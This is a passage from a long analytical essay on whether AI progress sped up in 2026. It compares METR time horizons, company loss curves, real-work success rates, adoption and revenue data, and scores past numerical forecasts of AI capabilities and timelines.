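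Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, partly tests the backlog explanation. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that never stalled would have less to catch up on, so Anthropic's milder acceleration supports gw's account of OpenAI. But any acceleration at Anthropic can't be explained by a backlog at OpenAI and would need another cause, such as the larger size of Mythos or AI's help with research.

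Only the shapes of the two curves are worth comparing, because the companies used different test texts and Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim notes. If two models predict a passage equally well, but the first splits it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,400, a loss of 0.70 per token for the first corresponds to 0.50 for the second.

### Why loss sped up when test scores did not

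If OpenAI's models suddenly became much better at prediction, one would expect their test scores to rise faster too, but neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) shows a matching speed-up. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's ECI scores rose faster while its models' prediction loss barely changed.

Techkoll reports that on 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason for the mismatch. A model's success on a test depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens together. A model that writes out its reasoning can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. If it gets better at this, its scores rise even if it predicts single tokens no better. ECI and MCI let models write at length, so they capture both kinds of progress, while pretraining loss captures only improvements in predicting each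 token.

The researchers think the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could produce a break in one measure but not the other.

| | Gain in a typical year before the break | Gain in the year after it |
|---|---|---|
| From better prediction | 2 points | 9 points |
| From better use of many tokens | 12 points | 5 points |
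| Total test score | 14 points | 14 points |

Prediction improves more than four times as fast after the break, yet the total score rises in a straight line. The weak point of this explanation is that gains from later training have to slow by about as much as gains from pretraining speed up. That could be a coincidence, or it could be because a company has to divide limited researchers and chips between the two. Alternatively, OpenAI may not have finished applying reinforcement learning to its better base models, in which case ECI should speed up later.

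METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports and does not necessarily represent its view. If the idea is right, the sharp bend in OpenAI's loss is weak evidence of how fast its models are improving overall. OpenAI may have moved from one source of progress to another without changing its overall speed, which would be evidence against a strong feedback loop there so far. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

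### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The public evidence best supports a mixture of causes. Reinforcement learning and larger models probably account for much of Anthropic's early acceleration, and OpenAI's backlog accounts for much of the bend in its loss. AI is certainly helping researchers, and METR's judgment is a good reason to think this help now matters a lot at Anthropic. But the case that it has doubled the pace of progress depends heavily on evidence Anthropic has withheld.

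Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release date. If the 2026 models have about the same loss as older models would have reached with the same compute, larger training runs caused the break. If their loss is much lower, better algorithms must have contributed. It would then matter when OpenAI's researchers found those algorithms. If they came from a backlog, many would date from 2024 and 2025, when AI could do much less of the work.

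The loss of the next few models will also help test gw's explanation. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, perhaps at about the long-run average of 0.05 a year. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year for another year or more, without an unusual increase in compute, the decline would be hard to explain as catching up.

For ECI, the best comparison is between companies. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time as its researchers hand more work to agents, and other companies that rely heavily on AI should speed up too. If nostalgebraist is right, each company should get about one doubling when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning, however much its researchers use AI. The most useful case would be a company that adopts reinforcement learning at that scale and research agents at clearly different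 times.

The cost of agents may provide another test of Cotra's account. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that a researcher at the company's 90th percentile of token use used $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings. In Cotra's account, AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, so progress should slow if spending levels off and the agents do not become more efficient. If progress instead continues at the same speed, AI labour was probably less important than her calculation implies.

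Public contests offer evidence that companies can't redact. METR has sorted the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contests of this kind record each improvement and who or what found it, and they hold the hardware fixed, so a faster rate of improvement can't come from buying more chips. But they are much smaller in scale than the work at a leading company, and an agent that speeds up a small training run well may not be as good at planning a large one.

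Companies could help settle the question by randomly choosing some research teams to have less access to AI for a few weeks and comparing their results with those of other teams. This would measure the gain in labour directly instead of inferring it from the pace of progress. However, it would slow a company in a race, and a few weeks would be too short to show the effect on a finished model. Anthropic could more easily release the redacted evidence later, when it no longer helps competitors. Mowshowitz does not want to wait and suggests that Congress should subpoena it.

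## Whether growth on tests carries over to real work and the economy

Researchers measure AI progress mostly with tests, which leave out much of what people do at work. METR calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than real paid labour. The tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Weaker performance at work than on tests does not by itself refute an exponential trend. If real tasks are harder for AI than test tasks by a constant factor, its performance at work improves at the same rate as on tests, but with a delay. For example, a time horizon that is 33 times shorter at work than on tests is about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. If the factor keeps growing, the trend on tests is a poor guide to real work.

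METR has reported a gap between test performance and real work since it introduced the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that AI models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. In March 2026, METR looked at code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks would do acceptable work on only about 40%. Feedback from a person might make some of the rejected changes acceptable, since human programmers also revise their work after a review.

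METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents inside AI companies that could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is enormous and getting wider. He compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI. All his figures are 80% time horizons, and he gets the benchmark-based ones mainly by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into hours on METR's scale.

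| Estimate of the 80% time horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the leading ECI score on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI (26.7 hours divided by 133) and about nine minutes for Google (26.7 hours divided by 177). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data of this kind when they built their models.

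OpenAI describes AI doing much longer tasks than Naam's twelve minutes. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two descriptions are compatible because the intern works under human direction. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. Naam's figure is for agents that have to succeed four times out of five.

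### Checking the figures

OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify the work that its researchers hand to coding agents. The classifying agent judges whether the coding agent succeeded at each task, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The classifying agent also estimates how long each task would take a person, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) followed in November with an updated method. According to EconoTimes' report on the post, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

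These two success rates are enough for a rough check on Naam, because METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers. The calculation below treats the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of the endpoints of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

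The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so his estimate is reasonable. He is also right that this horizon grew very slowly. But the 50% horizon from the same data doubled about every five months, which is not far from the pace on METR's tests.

The 50% figures are more reliable here because they are closer to the lengths of the tasks in the data. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is far below two hours, so small errors change it a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only five minutes. The fitted curves also imply that the October agents were worse than the March agents at tasks shorter than about eight minutes, which is hard to believe. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

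OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they assign harder work as the agents improve, the success rates understate the improvement. Success also varies widely by type of work, so a single horizon for all research work averages over large differences. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

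OpenAI's figures therefore support Naam's claim of a large gap much better than his claim that the gap is growing.

### Objections to the ratios

Naam responds to critics who doubt that ECI is the right measure, suspect that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies he studied, or point out that some tasks may be impossible.

The doubt about ECI matters most for his largest ratios. The 26.7 hours was converted, not measured, and is well above the 16 hours beyond which METR had warned that its measurements were unreliable. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about one hour on METR's tasks. That model came out in February, so the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to reach 26.7 hours by 1 September. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about four hours, and the gap to OpenAI's 12 minutes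 would be a factor of about 19 instead of 133.

The gap is smaller with a higher starting point. Todd estimated an 80% horizon of around six hours for Claude Mythos, which came out two months after Opus 4.6. At the same growth rate, that would reach about 16 hours by September, and the gap would be a factor of nearly 80. But Todd's estimate also came from a conversion, using Anthropic's version of the index. The choice of conversion can change the gap severalfold, though no reasonable choice eliminates it.

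Anthropic's lead can explain only part of the gap. The estimate for 1 September uses the best score at any company, so it may compare one company's model with another company's work. Comparing OpenAI's work with OpenAI's own model cuts the ratio from 133 to 33, and Anthropic's lead does not explain the remaining factor of 33.

Anthropic's own agents might still do better at real work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and notes that people remain involved where AI automates parts of it. But METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Naam calls it irresponsible that Anthropic removed the most compelling evidence from METR's report, and wants the company to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

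The objection about impossible tasks matters because even a small share of them can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Researchers sometimes ask an agent to fix something it has no access to, or to make an idea work that can't work. If 10% of requests are like this, the agent must succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. That means odds of eight to one instead of four to one, which halves the 80% horizon if β is 1 in METR's formula. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the odds must be 16 to one and the horizon falls to a quarter of its original length. At 20% or more, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

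In this formula, a constant share of impossible tasks shortens the horizon but doesn't slow its growth, because the horizon stays a fixed fraction of what it would be without them. The objection therefore helps explain the size of the gap, but not any widening of it.

An hour may also mean different things in the two datasets. The people METR timed were usually new to the project, while an OpenAI researcher may know the code well. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code and works three times as fast as a newcomer, one OpenAI hour equals three METR hours, and a factor of 33 becomes 11.

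### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, METR tested models on work that no program can score. Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research in their update to the time horizon. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

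The models had still made real progress within a year, though. On the design task, METR calls recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model can evidently meet this bar without being useful to METR's staff.

Two verbal grades can't show whether that progress was exponential. One grade is higher than the other, but the distance between them isn't defined, so nobody can say how long the next step of the same size will take. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The result is therefore good evidence that judgment lags behind coding, but weak evidence about whether judgment is catching up.

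A plausible reason for the lag is that training by reinforcement learning requires a score for each of a model's many attempts. When a program can check the answers, a company can run a million attempts for little more than the cost of the computing. If an expert needed half an hour to judge each attempt, a million would take 500,000 hours, or 250 working years. Some decisions, such as the choice of a research direction, are even harder to score because they may not prove right or wrong for months, and by then many other things have affected the outcome.

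Cut-and-dried tasks are easy both to train on and to use in tests, which is why tests favour them, as Naam points out. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found was mostly in programming and mathematics, which AI companies had deliberately targeted. Scores can therefore rise faster without an equal change in other kinds of work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark is not designed well enough for its role as a leading indicator of AI progress.

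Under this explanation, judgment could still catch up. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over, as better planning probably does, and companies can pay experts to grade a smaller number of attempts. Either could improve judgment quickly, but not necessarily at the same rate as the time horizon grows.

### Why adoption takes time

Even an AI that did well at real work would change the economy only as fast as people put it to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Adoption can go only as fast as people change their habits, companies reorganise and institutions write new rules. They expect adoption to be slower still in fields where mistakes are dangerous,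 such as medicine.

Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. By analogy, a company that gives each employee an AI assistant but changes nothing else may see little benefit.

More recent results have not changed Narayanan's and Kapoor's views much. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI can do every office task that people can specify. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised by models' weakness on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests.

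The argument applies less well inside AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was nearly universal within OpenAI but lower and more uneven outside it. The people who build AI know the tools, control their own computer systems and can reorganise their work quickly. AI could therefore speed up AI research well before it changes an ordinary insurance company. Slow adoption elsewhere would still limit the money available for chips, but it would not stop the research directly.

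### Series that grew at different rates

Todd's favourite measure of AI is revenue, because companies are unlikely to pay for something useless. Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, and found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Because the growth rate itself rose, revenue appears to have grown faster than exponentially.

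Much of the acceleration comes from adding two companies' revenues together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year while Anthropic grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. The total of two exponentials with different growth rates always accelerates, because the faster-growing one makes up a rising share. Once Anthropic makes up most of the total, combined growth can stay near tenfold only if Anthropic keeps up its pace.

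OpenAI's revenue later appeared to stall. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A company that triples its revenue every year would grow by about 20% in two months, so flat revenue is a real departure from the trend. But The Next Web reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, and two flat months are too few to show that the longer trend has ended.

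AI use has grown at very different speeds among different groups. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher used about $600 worth of AI agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Part of that increase came from more expensive models, and the figure doesn't measure what researchers achieve with the agents.

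AI use among workers in general has risen gradually. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November 2026, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Neither share can grow exponentially for long, because doubling the first once or the second three times would take it past 100%.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. The size of the effect may still have changed, since a company counts once whether AI adds 1% to its profit or 20%. But if the benefits were spreading as fast as AI revenue, more companies should have reported them.

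Rapid progress in AI can have a small overall effect. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily each save a tenth of their working time. The total saving is 1.6% of all working time. If better models double what each user saves, the total is still only 3.2%. Larger effects require more users, or changes in how companies organise work.

Mathematics, by contrast, has seen a sudden jump. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a whole year was four. No steady exponential fitted to the earlier counts would have predicted this increase.

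Models that improve at a constant rate can still produce such a jump. Famous open problems are hard almost by definition, because people solved the easier ones long ago. A model may therefore solve none of them for years, then many within months once it can handle the easiest. The count must also slow eventually, because a list of 100 problems can run out. Mathematics also suits current training unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, and companies don't have to reorganise to use the result.

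In METR's August 2026 note *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether other kinds of discovery have sped up. Most of djbinder's six months had not yet passed at that point. Such records are useful because they track real results rather than test scores, but they also depend on how many people are looking and what they apply the AI to.

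| Series | Change | Shape so far |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, eightfold annual rate in early 2026 | Faster than exponential, largely because of the mix of companies |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $50 billion, little changed in the two months to the end of November 2026 | Flat, but over a very short period |
| Active Codex users | More than fivefold in the first half of 2026 | Fast enough to be exponential, but over a short period |
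| Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | From 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 | About three percentage points a month; it can't exceed 100% |
| US employees who use AI daily | 16% in the third quarter of 2026 | Gradual rise |
| Companies reporting an effect on profit | 37% | Flat |
| Most-discussed mathematical problems resolved | 32 in six months, against a previous record of four in a year | Sudden |

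No single growth rate fits this table. Spending and use come closest to exponential growth, while shares of workers and companies change slowly and solved problems arrive in a burst. AI's effect can look explosive or negligible if someone picks only one row.

### Evidence that would show whether the trends carry over

The best test would keep the real tasks fixed, so that people couldn't assign harder work to better agents. OpenAI could save a few hundred requests from its researchers, record how long people need to complete them, and give the same requests to each new model. The researchers who made the requests would grade the results without knowing which model produced them. The collection should exclude impossible requests. It should include tasks that take a few minutes as well as ones that take days, so that nobody has to extrapolate to find the 80% horizon.

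Such a test should give clearly different results depending on which claim is right. If OpenAI's 80% horizon started at 12 minutes and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about two hours in a year. If it doubled every 19 months, as the rough calculation from March and October suggests, it would reach only about 19 minutes. We could distinguish these results even if the measurements were off by a factor of two. Growth near the faster rate would mean that real work follows the tests after a delay, while growth near the slower rate would confirm Naam's view that the gap is widening.

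To track models' judgment, METR could keep asking them to design tests and record what share of the designs its staff use. That share would be easier to interpret than a verbal grade, especially for models whose developers had not trained them on similar tasks. A rise from zero to half within a year or two would suggest that judgment improves as coding does, only later. If the share stayed near zero while coding horizons grew tenfold, the coding trend would be a poor guide to the rest of AI research.

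The results of companies that buy AI are better evidence of its economic effect than the revenue of companies that sell it. That revenue can rise for a while because customers are experimenting, but they will not keep multiplying their spending if they gain nothing from it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, buyers' profits will respond slowly, and first in firms that have reorganised their work. A rapid rise in profits or output per worker across many industries, including at firms that had changed little else, would be strong evidence against their view.

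## How numerical forecasts of AI progress have fared

If AI progress followed an exact law, anyone who had found the law could predict progress accurately. Since late 2024, forecasters have published many numerical predictions for specific dates, and some can now be checked. Most of these were too low, a few were too high, and some forecasters made both mistakes within about a year.

### Todd's scoring

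In October 2026, Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only a little.

Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute announced the panel in November 2025, with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. Todd had joined that August.

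| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above every group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
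| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made his forecasts for LEAP 16 months before the end of 2026. Most people expected AI models to reach a three-hour horizon by then, but the models took only eight months. The AI researchers were much further off on the mathematics question. More than 1,000 of them answered a survey in December 2024, and their median forecast was 29 years, but it took less than two.

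Todd had put the chance of that breakthrough by December 2027 at 7%. An event with a 7% probability should happen about one time in 14, so one such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But Todd also traces the miss to his mistaken view that AI might be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers.

Todd's rule of thumb is to expect six to 18 months when company leaders say something will happen in six. The upper end is three times the stated wait, or a year late. A five-year forecast off by the same factor would be ten years late.

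### How the questions affect the verdict

People answered LEAP's questions before anyone knew the results, so their answers are better evidence than predictions collected afterwards. But the questions on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon overlap, because all three measure success at mathematics or programming with checkable answers, where progress has been fastest. Someone who underestimated that kind of progress would miss all three, so those misses aren't independent. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

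A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had graded five, four of them as misses. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce. This fits Todd's finding that leaders were too optimistic, but the selection also favours misses. Bold predictions attract attention, and those with short deadlines can be marked wrong as soon as the date passes, while sceptics who give no date can't be marked wrong.

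The choice of forecasters also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a separate survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI called this fairly close to the result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

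These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score in 2025 than Todd expected a year later, and Todd was more optimistic than most of LEAP. On this benchmark, they therefore look accurate while LEAP looks badly wrong. "Almost everyone underestimated AI" fairly describes LEAP's forecasts for 2026, but it is too strong for all numerical forecasts since 2024.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

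In January 2026, when the best AI model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised that figure in case the faster recent trend was real.

Seven weeks later, Cotra judged the forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, so a single doubling in the next ten months would reach her median forecast. AI agents given precise instructions had also written a C compiler, the kind of project that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

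METR's revised estimates from late January show how the two guesses could differ so much. The next table extends Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes at three doubling times, which METR got by starting the trend in different years.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon on 20 November 2026 | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 22 hours |
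| 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 89 hours | 122 hours |

Cotra's January median is close to the slowest of these forecasts, and her March guess is closer to the fastest. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, for November, which is near the middle forecast. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of the year. The January median would then be about half the actual horizon, and a forecast of 100 hours would be about twice it.

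Neither miss is large compared with the measurement error, since ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. One result in five should fall above the 80th percentile, so an outcome somewhat above it is not a clear failure either. The range still looks too narrow. Going from five hours to 40 by the end of the year requires a doubling every 4.3 months. Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance of faster growth, although METR had already found a doubling time of about three and a half months for 2024 models.

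Her March revision may have overcorrected because it relied heavily on one noisy measurement. METR later showed that reasonable corrections could lower Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours. Reaching 24 hours by December from there would have required a doubling every six months, so her original forecast would have looked ordinary.

### Rapid growth that came late

ryan_greenblatt made the opposite error in early 2025, when he thought that eight-hour horizons by August were plausible. After GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes, he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

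He now expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. This forecast has been too slow so far. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to about 16 hours by November 2026, or 24 hours using METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5, but Faisal's figure is about 40 hours.

He also gave a 25% chance to a faster course, in which AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. He calculated that the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days for this to happen. The recent doubling time of about 110 days is closer to that pace than to the one in his main forecast.

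His revision was reasonable given what he knew. Growth in 2025 was consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by a return to the old pace. But eight months was too short to show which rate would last. Someone scoring forecasts in August 2025 would have concluded that the optimists were wrong, while Todd, scoring them 14 months later, concluded that almost everyone had been too cautious.

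### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later and published its reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that in the original scenario, AI would pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Todd notes that these dates were modes, describing the single most likely course of events, and not medians. A mode can be years earlier than a median. If 2027 is the most likely year but has only a 20% chance, and the rest of the probability is spread over several decades, the median may fall in the 2030s. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out.

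Corrections to the project's original model then added more than two years to its median forecast. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at almost everything was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by January 2026. Newspapers covered the delay, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the coverage, including the Guardian's, contained substantial errors.

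In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. The scenario placed the step from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of its pace, that step would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

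By April the forecasts were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress at his new rate.

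Doubts about that required horizon led the forecasters to look for a different measure. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so their simple version assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially. The time left until an automated coder is then

t = d × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

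where U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would give and d is the doubling time of U − 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months, which give 21 months, or spring 2028. Today's uplift makes a large difference. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in an April survey, the wait falls to 13 months. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it grows to nearly four years.

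Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon all gave about the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, so their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

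Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive one from the model, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. If a rival forecaster had given it 20%, the result would favour the rival by at least five to one.

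After a year and a half of revisions, the authors' forecasts are back near the original scenario's dates. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

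One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. If 40 of a forecaster's 1,000 simulations contain a large enough speed-up by November, the new forecast comes entirely from those 40. It therefore depends on a part of the model that the forecaster had thought unlikely and had little reason to examine closely. This method gives a median of February 2027, and adding an estimate of the speed-up in May makes that median later. Extrapolating the labour gains that researchers report gives mid-2028.

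The surprise also depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, well below the 1.7 that prompted the revision.

In August, the authors thought AI's speed-up of research was well behind the scenario. In November, they calculated that it was five months ahead. The speed-up may have grown quickly, but a change that large in three months probably means that at least one of the estimates was badly off.

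Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks that forecasters are reacting too quickly and that more compute for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks people should have revised their forecasts months before METR's report, because AI companies had already described their faster progress.

### Wrong rates, wrong curves and vague milestones

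The forecasts by Cotra and ryan_greenblatt mainly got the rate wrong. An exponential with a different doubling time would have come close, and a few new measurements were enough to reveal the error. Todd made a similar error in early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether growth would continue at its faster pace or return to the earlier one. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but growth continued at the faster pace.

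Another mistake is to choose the wrong type of curve. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model's odds of success double every year and its score rises from 2% to 4% in the first. Someone who adds two points a year will predict 14% after six years, but the true score will be about 57%. Re-estimating the yearly gain helps only briefly, because the next gain will be larger still. The S-curve with a June 2025 inflection point failed similarly, because no growth rate could have lifted it above its ceiling.

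Lifland and colleagues considered whether the AI Futures Project's error came from the model's inputs or its structure, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Better estimates will fix the model if only the inputs were wrong, but if the structure was wrong, their next forecast may miss in the same way.

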